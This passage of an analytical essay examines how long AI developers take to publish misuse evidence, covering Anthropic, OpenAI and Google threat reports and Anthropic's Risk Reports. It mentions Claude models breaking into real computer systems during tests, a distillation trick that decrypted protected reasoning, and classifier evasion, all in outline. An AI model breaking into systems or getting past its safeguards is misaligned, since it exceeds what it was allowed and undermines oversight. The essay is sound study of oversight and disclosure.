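The best evidence that safeguards protected Fable 5 is the only attempt to misuse it that Anthropic reports. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, wanted to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic's safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu's employees gave up on Fable and switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

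The bird flu case supports the same conclusion, but neither case shows that Fable 5 would stop a hacker, who may need only a few good answers. Distillation needs a huge number of answers, and a filter that spoils many of them can ruin the whole data set. Zhipu put more than 770,000 exchanges with Claude through one part of its process in ten days.

If safeguards are the main reason these models are missing, they have probably moved some of the misuse elsewhere, so total misuse may not have fallen. Zhipu and the bird flu researcher both ended up on older or weaker Claude models, and superseded models usually stay on sale for about a year. The records could also be unclear about which model was misused, because Fable 5 passes some sensitive questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not say whether it would count misuse of those answers under Fable or Opus.

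Another plausible reason is that the missing models had not been out long, though a new model can appear in misuse cases quickly. Zhipu was distilling Opus 4.8 in June, at most 33 days after its release. Opus 5 had been out for less than 96 days at the end of August, and it appears in the poxvirus case. The grant application in that case took an hour, and distillation starts producing useful data as soon as the accounts work. Building an espionage platform or a network of fake news sites takes much longer, and its operators have little reason to switch models halfway.

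The dates of the cases make lack of time look like a more important explanation. Outside distillation, Anthropic dates no activity in any individual case later than June 2026, although some undated cases may be more recent. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days before July. Distillation is the only area with cases dated to July and the only one with a Fable case. Anthropic may have finished few investigations of activity from the months when people could use Fable 5.

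Anthropic may also have missed misuse of Fable 5. Several groups in the September report used stolen access keys, which made their requests look like those of the keys' owners. Others split their work into harmless-looking pieces or went through services that kept no records. Anthropic needed outside help to find some of them. A tip from a research project on the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped it off about one in Kenya.

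Classifiers make this harder to judge because they both block requests and alert investigators. The military biology case began with a blocked request. If somebody gets past the classifier on Fable 5, Anthropic gets no alert, just as if nobody had tried. The data retention Anthropic requires for Fable 5 helps, but somebody still has to find a reason to look at the records within 30 days.

According to The Next Web, the White House has said that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, distilled Fable, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's count. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, and that the vast majority went to Opus, but it does not say which models received the rest. If some went to Fable and Moonshot trained on the answers, there were two Fable cases.

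Fable 5's short time in use and the slow pace of investigations could explain most of the gap, even if its safeguards were no better than Opus 4.8's. The Zhipu case suggests they were better, at least against large-scale copying of cybersecurity answers. For other kinds of misuse, the September report should barely change a reader's estimate of Fable 5's risk. Anthropic could make the absence more informative by publishing how often people tried to misuse each model and how often its classifiers stopped them.

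### The study of 832 banned accounts

Three months before the September report, Anthropic published a more systematic study of cyber misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those for which they had enough detail. They summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, recording 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

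They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any one of them is zero. Guru and colleagues added three components instead:

risk score = threat posed by the person + Claude's contribution + actual or potential impact

An account used to build working malware therefore still gets a substantial score even if it had no known victim. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

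The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Most people used Claude to prepare attacks, and 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network. Those accounts had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to danger. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while some low-risk accounts used more. The group differed in how it got Claude to link the steps of an attack and carry them out.

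The rise in risk is probably at least partly real, because the techniques that became more common are ones people use after breaking into a network. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The scores also draw on Anthropic's own classifiers, which changed during the year, and the 832 accounts are not a random sample of those it banned. The scores are not broken down by model, so readers cannot tell whether accounts using Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, all released in the second half of the year, scored higher than the rest.

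When the study came out on 3 June 2026, its oldest data was 429 to 459 days old. Anthropic had released seven flagship models in that time, starting with Opus 4. The newest data was two to three months old and came from when Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had since replaced it, and Fable 5 followed six days after the study. Some of the findings had reached the public earlier, because Verizon used eleven months of the data in its 2026 report on data breaches.

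## Periodic reports and single-case notices at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google publish threat reports more often than Anthropic, and OpenAI has also published some cases individually. Both practices should shorten the public lag, because a finished case doesn't have to wait as long for others to be ready. So far the lag has shortened less than one might expect.

### OpenAI's collected reports

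On 21 February 2025, OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a collection of case studies on people who had misused its models. It published three more collections over the following year. Its publications on misuse became narrower from June 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI published | Days since the previous publication |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Collected report | – |
| 5 June 2025 | Collected report | 104 |
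| 7 October 2025 | Collected report | 124 |
| 25 February 2026 | Collected report | 141 |
| 10 June 2026 | Report on two Chinese influence operations | 105 |
| 25 August 2026 | Notice on one Russian influence operation | 76 |
| 30 September 2026 | Notice on one campaign to extract model reasoning | 36 |
| 8 October 2026 | Report on a Russian and an Iranian influence operation | 8 |

If investigations finish at an even rate, the average wait for the next collection, over the three gaps between collections, is:

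(104² + 124² + 141²) / (2 × (104 + 124 + 141)) ≈ 62 days

The gaps are squared because more cases fall in a long gap and the wait for each is longer. This wait alone takes up most of the 75-day median interval between OpenAI's flagship models, and writing and checking take additional time.

In return, readers get some sense of proportion. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* contains ten cases, four of them probably from China. Others included a job scam apparently from Cambodia and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. OpenAI's February 2026 collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covers romance scams, other fraud and four influence operations. As with Anthropic's selection, though, the counts do not show how common each kind of misuse is.

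Collections of cases also show patterns that no single case could establish. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI observed that people misusing AI were adding it to their existing methods, and that a growing number used several AI models. One Russian operation that had returned after an earlier ban used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. When attackers combine models this way, it is hard to tell how much harm any one release has added.

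### Notices about one operation

The August 2026 notice, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), concerns accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts. The institute's website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from other people's research.

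OpenAI does not say when the operators began using ChatGPT. The website was registered in February 2025, 543 to 570 days before the notice, and the promotion probably cannot have lasted longer than that. OpenAI describes the site as it stood on 17 July 2026, so it was apparently investigating at least 39 days before publication.

The notice doesn't include a model version. OpenAI released six flagship models between August 2025 and July 2026, so if the campaign ran for most of that time, it probably used several. The omission matters little for this kind of misuse because any of those models could write a short post praising a think tank. The evidence therefore stays nearly as useful after a successor comes out.

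The September notice, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes misuse more closely tied to the model itself, an attempt to extract its protected reasoning. This is the internal record of how the model works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users because competitors could train their own models on it. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it into plain text.

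Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw a low level of activity on 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign. OpenAI published the notice on 30 September, 91 days after the first activity and 64 days after the last.

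OpenAI dates the earliest observed activity to the first week of July, which makes the interval 85 to 91 days. OpenAI may not have noticed the activity that week, because investigators could have found the first traces in the logs later.

OpenAI refers only to "our models" when introducing the case, and Johnson's article doesn't specify the version either. GPT-5.5 was the flagship when the campaign began, and GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it on 9 July. The table shows the lag for each model.

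| If the operators used | Days from release to the end of the campaign | Days from release to publication | Days as OpenAI's newest flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95 | 159 | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 83 | 56 |

In both cases the public lag was longer than the model's time as the flagship. Unlike Anthropic in the espionage case, OpenAI had a realistic chance to publish before the next launch. It stopped the campaign 37 days before releasing GPT-6 Astra and published 27 days after that release.

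A company can publish a notice about one operation as soon as the investigation closes, which removes the wait for the next collection but not the other causes of delay. This one appeared 64 days after the campaign ended, about as long as an average case would have waited for the next collection.

### Whether the notices have replaced the collections

OpenAI appears to have published no new collection as broad as the earlier ones by 5 December 2026, 283 days after the last one, which is twice the longest earlier gap. However, neither the June report nor the August notice announces an end to the collections, and OpenAI's wording suggests that it sees the newer publications as part of the same series. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is labelled "June 2026 Threat Report" and refers to the February collection as "our last threat report". *Disrupting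 AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October, links to the collections and the June report in a single sentence about the company's work over two and a half years.

The dates are also consistent with OpenAI having kept its periodic reports but narrowed each to a theme, with the August and September notices as extras. The June report came 105 days after the February collection, and the October report came 120 days after the June one, both within the old range of 104 to 141 days. But OpenAI may instead be publishing cases as they become ready. OpenAI (2025) had already published a separate page on a Russian operation with an outlet called Newstop Africa, which may be the returning operation in the October 2025 collection.

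OpenAI's four publications from June to October 2026 cover a somewhat narrower range of misuse than before. They describe five influence campaigns and the extraction campaign. None of the six operations is a scam or a break-in, so readers cannot tell from these publications whether criminals had stopped using OpenAI's models for fraud and hacking or OpenAI had not written those cases up.

OpenAI rates influence operations on a common scale, which makes up for part of this loss. The Breakout Scale measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI put the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign from the June report in Category One, meaning it stayed on one platform and reached no wider audience, and placed the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three. The Russian operation in the October report reached Category Five, the first at that level that OpenAI had disrupted, according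 to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Readers can therefore compare these cases even though OpenAI published them months apart. The September notice concerns a different kind of harm, so the scale doesn't apply to it.

Publishing by theme also gives a developer more room to choose cases that suit it. OpenAI acknowledged that the two operations in the June report attracted almost no real engagement. One campaigned against building data centres, on which OpenAI depends, and the other had links to accounts spreading false claims that ChatGPT had leaked user data. In a report that also covered a series of scams and break-ins, these two failed campaigns about AI policy would probably have looked minor.

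In November 2026, OpenAI tried another format, an overview of its work against distillation. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI had been banning thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, with a marked rise in the summer. The overview also describes an experiment on why protected reasoning is valuable. OpenAI trained one copy of a base model on a stronger model's full reasoning and another copy on only the summaries and answers that users see. Training on the full reasoning generally gave better scores on cybersecurity tests. The overview, which came 51 or 52 days after the September notice, supplies some of the context missing from that notice.

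### Google's reports

In January 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and state-backed attackers, analysed the misuse of AI. It published an update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), that November, and has published updates roughly every quarter since.

| Date of report | Days since the previous report | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | About nine months | Update to the January 2025 analysis |
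| 12 February 2026 | 99 | Last quarter of 2025 |
| 11 May 2026 | 88 | Since the February report |
| 8 September 2026 | 120 | Since the May report |
| 16 November 2026 | 69 | Probably since the September report |

By the same calculation as for OpenAI, the average wait for the next of Google's 2026 reports would be about 49 days. This estimate is too low because it assumes that each report covers everything up to its publication date. Google's February 2026 report stopped at the end of December, so its newest findings were 43 days old at publication and its oldest could have been 134 days old.

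A regular schedule also gives a company less freedom to choose when to publish. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* points out that the February report came out just before the Munich Security Conference, where it would have had an attentive audience. But the report was also due around then.

Google draws on more than its own model's logs. The May 2026 report also uses findings from Mandiant, the Google business that helps organisations after a break-in, and the series covers AI tools that Google did not make. Google can therefore learn of misuse through its work with victims, including cases where the attacker never used Gemini. However, when another company holds the records, Google may not know which model the attacker used.

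That does not explain why the version is missing when the attacker used Gemini. Google's introductions to its 2026 reports refer to "Gemini" without naming a version, so readers of those summaries can follow how attackers' methods develop but cannot calculate an evidence lag for a particular model. The November 2026 report, for example, describes a move from simple prompts to systems of several AI agents that work with little supervision. As with the espionage campaign, readers cannot tell how much of the change came from better models. The report also came out just before Gemini 4 Neon became available, so it could not show how the public would misuse Google's newest model.

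### The case for delaying publication

OpenAI's extraction case gives the clearest reason to delay disclosure. OpenAI said the weakness also existed in other companies' models, and describing the trick before those companies had fixed it would have encouraged people to try it there. OpenAI fixed the bug in its own systems and shared information with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier model developers. It declined to tell CyberScoop more "for security reasons". The dates of the other developers' fixes are not public, nor is the date of OpenAI's own, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the 64 days this reason justifies.

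This kind of secrecy also becomes less useful as other people find similar weaknesses. Outside researchers reported one to OpenAI in August, weeks before the notice. The argument for secrecy applies more to the method than to the existence of the campaign. OpenAI could have announced in early August that somebody had extracted protected reasoning on a large scale, and named the affected models, without explaining the method.

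Publishing early can also spoil an investigation or an attempt to prevent an attack. In May 2026, Google described an attacker who had a zero-day exploit (a way to use a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about), probably developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks that finding the exploit may have prevented this. Announcing it before the software's maker could respond might have led the attacker to act sooner. As in the espionage case, though, this reason for waiting is weaker once the AI developer has banned the accounts.

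A delay helps victims whose networks are still open to intruders, but not other victims. The Burke Institute's website presented an Australian food scientist, under her own name and photograph, as a migration expert, and she had good reason to want to know soon. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) recounts that in the October report's Iranian case, seven invented journalists placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. The earliest article dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, the month of the report. Until the editors knew, they might accept more articles. A private warning to each outlet would have been faster and more useful to them than a published report. OpenAI did not name the outlets.

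Attribution takes time as well, and wrongly accusing a company or country can do it lasting damage. In the extraction case, OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot, the Chinese AI company, were behind a core group of the accounts. It published no technical evidence for this claim and was unsure whether all the activity was related. If OpenAI spent much of the 64 days on attribution, it published little of that work in a form readers could check.

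A developer can also publish a useful report while leaving the question open. In August, OpenAI said it could not determine how the Russian operators were connected to the people in Israel who represented the institute. In October, it described signs of a link between the Latin American operation and a successor to the Wagner Group's influence network, but did not say who was responsible.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in late June 2026 of a distillation campaign that had run from 22 April to 5 June. The accusation came about three weeks after the campaign ended, compared with nine weeks for OpenAI, though Anthropic may have had no comparable flaw to repair first. The quick accusation did not end the problem, since Anthropic's September threat report lists distillation by Alibaba into July.

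### Confidential sharing

Most of these reasons for delay apply to telling the public, so a developer could still tell a smaller group earlier. OpenAI says it shared both October cases with the relevant authorities. Other developers are an even more obvious group to tell, because the same people often attack several of them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarises an advisory in which three US agencies say that Chinese AI companies sent their requests through developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms and unofficial resellers, and switched routes automatically when one closed. With requests spread across these routes, a single developer sees only some of the traffic.

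Early sharing can make the eventual publication more reliable. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic writes that in some cases its attribution was confirmed by industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A developer that shares its suspicions in the first week may therefore confirm them sooner, and other developers can search their records before deleting them.

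Customers, independent researchers and smaller developers outside the arrangement still have to wait for the publication, and they cannot tell what the participants knew when they released their next models. Competitors who share information confidentially also don't have much reason to publish sooner, since those who can act already have what they need. One remedy would be a publication deadline, like those security researchers commonly set when they report a software flaw. The developer would tell its partners at once and publish at least the model, the dates and the type of misuse within a fixed number of days. With a limit of 30 days from the end of the campaign, OpenAI would have had to publish the extraction case by 27 August, a week before GPT-6 Astra came out.

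## Anthropic's Risk Reports and reassessment on a fixed rhythm

Anthropic sets no deadline for its threat reports, but it has set one for its assessments of catastrophic risk. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not the company is about to release a model. Anthropic must therefore regularly reassess models already on sale, and can take into account how people have used them since launch.

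### From capability triggers to a calendar

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the timing of a full risk assessment depended on how much the models had improved. Anthropic first made a quick check of a new or existing model. It went on to a comprehensive assessment if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in full. A model met this standard if either of the following was true:

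- Its results on risk-relevant tests had improved as much as if Anthropic had trained the earlier model with at least four times the computing power.
- Six months' worth of better fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment. Anthropic aimed to finish the testing and reach a decision within about a month. If it could not show that a model was well below a danger threshold, it had to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

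Misuse did not trigger an assessment under these rules. Evidence that spies had used Claude might have persuaded the officer to order one, but the officer did not have to. The release of Sonnet 4.5 did not require one either.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the triggers for reassessment with a fixed schedule. Anthropic still publishes a system card with each model, but Risk Reports no longer have to coincide with a launch.

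Anthropic has given several reasons that bear on this change. An early version of its policy called for comprehensive assessments every three months. Anthropic dropped that schedule in October 2024 because it had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic added that it wanted to assess its activities as a whole, including its security controls and safeguards, which a system card for a single model does not do.

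These arguments favor fewer, more thorough reports, but none of them concerns misuse evidence. Scheduled Risk Reports still suit that evidence better than launch-day documents do, because they cover models the public has been using for months. They also remain due when releases slow down, which is when a rule based on new capabilities would produce the fewest assessments.

### What a Risk Report has to cover

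Section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets the rules on the timing and scope of Risk Reports. Each report has a coverage date, and Anthropic commits to making the report complete up to that date. The coverage date can be at most 30 days before publication. A report may include newer information, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it is complete.

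Version 3.0 had no coverage date, so a report had to cover every model that was publicly available when the report was published. Anthropic introduced the date because it wanted to hold Risk Reports to a higher standard than system cards without having to incorporate very recent changes at short notice. It also wanted the reports to stay applicable for several months.

A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic offers to the public on the coverage date, including superseded ones. It also covers an internal model if Anthropic has determined by publication that the model could pose much greater risks than the models in an earlier Risk Report. Only risks from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and from automated research count in this comparison. At a minimum, Anthropic must include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

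A Risk Report does not have to cover models retired before its coverage date, which for the August report was 15 July 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 was still on sale that day, so it was in scope even though Anthropic withdrew it nine days before publication. Claude Opus 4 had left Anthropic's own platforms on 15 June. Unless another company's platform still offered it, the August report did not have to cover it, even though it may have been the model that the spies used in 2025.

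For each model in scope, Anthropic must describe its test results and safeguards and, "as appropriate", other evidence it considered. The report therefore has to include a misuse case only if Anthropic considers it relevant to one of the catastrophic risks it assesses. Anthropic must also explain important changes in its safeguards since the previous report. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a shorter analysis called an off-cycle update.

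### How long a finding can wait

The calendar guarantees a relevant finding a place in a report, but not soon. Suppose that reports come out *P* months apart and each has a coverage date *c* months before publication. A finding made on the coverage date becomes public after *c* months. A finding made just afterwards misses that report, has to wait *P* months for the next coverage date, and becomes public *c* months after that. The wait therefore ranges from *c* to *P* + *c* months. If findings arrive at an even rate, the average is halfway between the two:

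average wait = (*c* + *P* + *c*) / 2 = *P*/2 + *c*

The table shows the result at the limits of what Anthropic's policy allows, counting 30 days as one month.

| Months between reports | Months from coverage date to publication | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

In every row except the first, the average wait is longer than the 69-day median interval between Anthropic's flagship releases.

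The longest wait is about the same as under version 2.2, which let Anthropic go six months without a trigger and then take a month to test. But under that version, a large jump in capability would have brought the next full assessment forward. Off-cycle updates now partly serve that purpose.

Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026, for example, had a coverage date of 15 July. A finding made on 16 July was not guaranteed a place in it and could wait 213 days for the next report, which is due by 14 February 2027. That wait is about three times the median interval between flagship releases.

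All these figures count from the day Anthropic makes the finding, so the internal lag has to be added. If the spies in 2025 used Opus 4.1, Anthropic finished its investigation 51 days after the model's release. With Risk Reports every six months, each covering events up to one month before publication, the average wait would have added 122 days, for a public lag of 173 days. Anthropic published its separate report on the campaign 100 days after the model's release. Risk Reports are therefore a poor substitute for threat reports as a way to warn people, but they could still be a good place to work out what a series of cases implies.

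### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report at least 167 days after the first, close to the six-month limit, and used the full 30 days allowed between the coverage date and publication. If relevant findings arrived evenly between the first report and the second report's coverage date, the second report came out about 100 days after a finding, on average.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since coverage date |
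|---|---|---|
| 8 July | The rule on coverage dates takes effect | −7 |
| 15 July | Coverage date | 0 |
| Between 16 July and 31 August | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | 1–47 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by Claude during tests | 15 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the Risk Report | 30 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 | 48 |
| 10 September | Anthropic publishes its threat report | 57 |
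| 20 October | METR reviews the section on misalignment | 97 |
| 5 November | METR reviews the section on automated research | 113 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | 117 |

The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers an unreleased model, Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily and which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The public has no access to Model 2, so the usual kind of misuse evidence cannot exist for the most capable model in the report.

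Anthropic used its freedom to include newer information. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and SiliconANGLE reports that it attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. A configuration error had let Claude models gain access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company first reported the incidents on 30 July, 15 days after the coverage date. Anthropic could have left them for the next report and kept the "very low" rating until then.

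Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic described it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) on 9 September, 26 days after the Risk Report. Urgent findings can therefore be published much sooner than the fixed schedule guarantees.

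These examples concern the behaviour of Anthropic's own models, but the same rule applies to misuse. Readers still cannot tell what Anthropic left out. If the August report doesn't mention something Anthropic learned between 15 July and 14 August, the omission is not evidence that Anthropic considered it unimportant.

The poxvirus case in the September threat report involved Opus 5, which came out after the August Risk Report's coverage date, so the Risk Report did not have to include the case. The public learned of it at most 56 days after it happened because Anthropic published the threat report. Otherwise, the public might not have learned of it until February 2027.

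Anthropic appears to have published no third Risk Report by 5 December 2026. Three months had passed since the August report on 14 November, but the third isn't late because its deadline is more than two months away. If it comes out after 8 December, its coverage date will be 9 November or later. Fable 5.1's whole time as Anthropic's newest flagship will then fall between two coverage dates. The third report will still have to cover Fable 5.1 if it is publicly available, but as a superseded model.

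### Reviews that came after the next release

Outside reviewers could notice misuse evidence that Anthropic has overlooked or played down. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust did not request one for the August report and that it should at least do so next time.

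METR reviewed two sections anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

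That reasoning makes the delay more important, because a rating that depends on what the models cannot yet do may stop being true as soon as a more capable one arrives. The review came out 67 days after the Risk Report and 97 days after the coverage date. Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

For the second review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. The public learned of this doubt 113 days after the coverage date and four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

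When a full review is required, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report. A review 30 days after publication would have appeared on 13 September. METR (2026) managed a similar pace for a narrower document, publishing its review of a February report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6 after 29 days. But an outside review that started only at publication would still have come out after Fable 5.1.

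Neither of the later reviews covers the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where misuse evidence is most likely to matter.

### Where misuse evidence enters

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk. The table gives the report's ratings and the safeguards listed in its summary.

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible | Internal monitoring, security controls, checks for dangerous goals |
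| Automated research and development | Very low | Monitoring of capabilities, checks for dangerous goals |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Classifiers, vetting of exempted users, searches for ways around the classifiers |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Monitoring of capabilities |

In the policy's section on known weapons, Anthropic lists threat intelligence among the protections for its more capable models, alongside measures such as a bug bounty programme that invites outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic says the purpose of threat intelligence is to help assess the threat of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Investigators can look for signs that somebody has found a reliable jailbreak and that it is spreading.

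An investigator who looked only for jailbreaks would have found little wrong in the biology cases in the September threat report. The bird flu researcher and those in the venom and toxin cases didn't need a jailbreak for most of their work. The bird flu researcher used Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had named in February as its most capable model with only the lighter protections.

The cases arguably belong in the category for new types of weapons, because they involved working scientists rather than novices. But Anthropic's February summary listed no threat intelligence for that category. On 26 May 2026, in the same month as most of the biology cases, Anthropic changed the category's threshold, which now depends on whether a model could replace scarce human experts for a well-funded team. A case like the bird flu research, where Claude's help was mainly clerical, provides little evidence about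 whether a model has crossed the new threshold.

Anthropic said it made the change to follow the threat more closely, and did not mention the misuse cases. Mowshowitz thought a model replacing experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. The bird flu case supports his concern, because a model can save an expert a lot of time without replacing anyone.

Misuse evidence doesn't seem to have caused the main rating changes in August. The higher rating for misalignment followed incidents in Anthropic's own tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists, attributes the changed assessment of known weapons to a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. It also reports less confidence in the rating for automated research, because the best tests had become too easy for the models.

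The investigators' work may still have had an effect. Evidence that nobody had found a widely usable jailbreak could have helped keep a rating low, and Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after the cases in its September threat report. But readers can't tell from the ratings how much a particular case changed Anthropic's estimate of the risk.

### Why cyber misuse is missing

Risk Reports would not have to cover the espionage and extortion campaigns of 2025, because none of the four categories includes people who use a model to break into networks. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities that needed further study. It did not yet know where to set a threshold or which safeguards to require. It also thought that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same capabilities. It hoped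 to publish updates about every six months.

Version 3.0 no longer contains that list. Its thresholds cover the same four areas as the February Risk Report. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as those that threaten human existence or destabilise global systems, and says it deals with other risks through its usage policy and other work. A campaign that breached a handful of its 30 targets falls well short of that definition.

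Mowshowitz understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but he still found it odd to leave them out and thought Anthropic needed to deal with them in practice. The August report partly supports his objection. Break-ins that Claude carried out by itself during tests raised one of the ratings because they were evidence of misalignment, but a similar break-in by a criminal using Claude would have no category of its own.

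The definition also excludes most of the misuse evidence that Anthropic publishes. Of the 44 hand-picked cases in its September threat report, only the five biology cases clearly fit one of the four categories. Anthropic's deadline for reassessing misuse therefore doesn't cover the kind it has reported often. Its last two threat reports were 301 days apart, well over the six months it allows between Risk Reports.

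Anthropic could keep its definition of catastrophe and still report on cyber misuse on the same schedule. A short section could list the cases Anthropic had found since the previous coverage date, the models involved and any changes to the safeguards. Its investigators would already have much of that material on file.

### Criticism of the rhythm

Mowshowitz judged the August report favourably overall. He had been sceptical of periodic Risk Reports and wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself. But he thought the one-month gap between the coverage date and publication, which would have seemed fine a year earlier, was now "quite a while".

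His complaint is fair, but the interval between reports matters more. If reports come out every six months, the longest interval allowed, removing the gap before publication would cut the average wait from four months to three. Keeping the gap but publishing every three months would cut it to two and a half.

More frequent reports could bring back the problems that made Anthropic abandon its earlier three-month schedule, and outsiders would have to read twice as many long documents. The smaller change might therefore be more practical. Anthropic could keep its coverage date for the main analysis and add a complete list of important later findings, without analysing them fully. Readers would then know which findings were not considered in the ratings.

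Anthropic aims to keep each report applicable for several months, which may also be too ambitious. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put confident limits on risk even over months. She was writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. Misuse is easier to observe, but people who misuse models can also change their methods within weeks, as the operator in the military biology case showed when it rebuilt its platform after a ban.

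Publishing a finding on time does not guarantee action. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict a model if it could not provide the required safeguards. Under version 3, its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what should happen to the model. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that Anthropic had given up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei defended the new version as necessary for flexibility.

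Flexibility could help with misuse evidence, which often takes a form nobody predicted. But it also allows a Risk Report to describe a serious problem without committing Anthropic to a particular response. The fixed schedule makes it harder for the company to avoid discussing the problem, since it must publish its reasoning and explain any important changes in its safeguards.

### Assessing several companies over the same period

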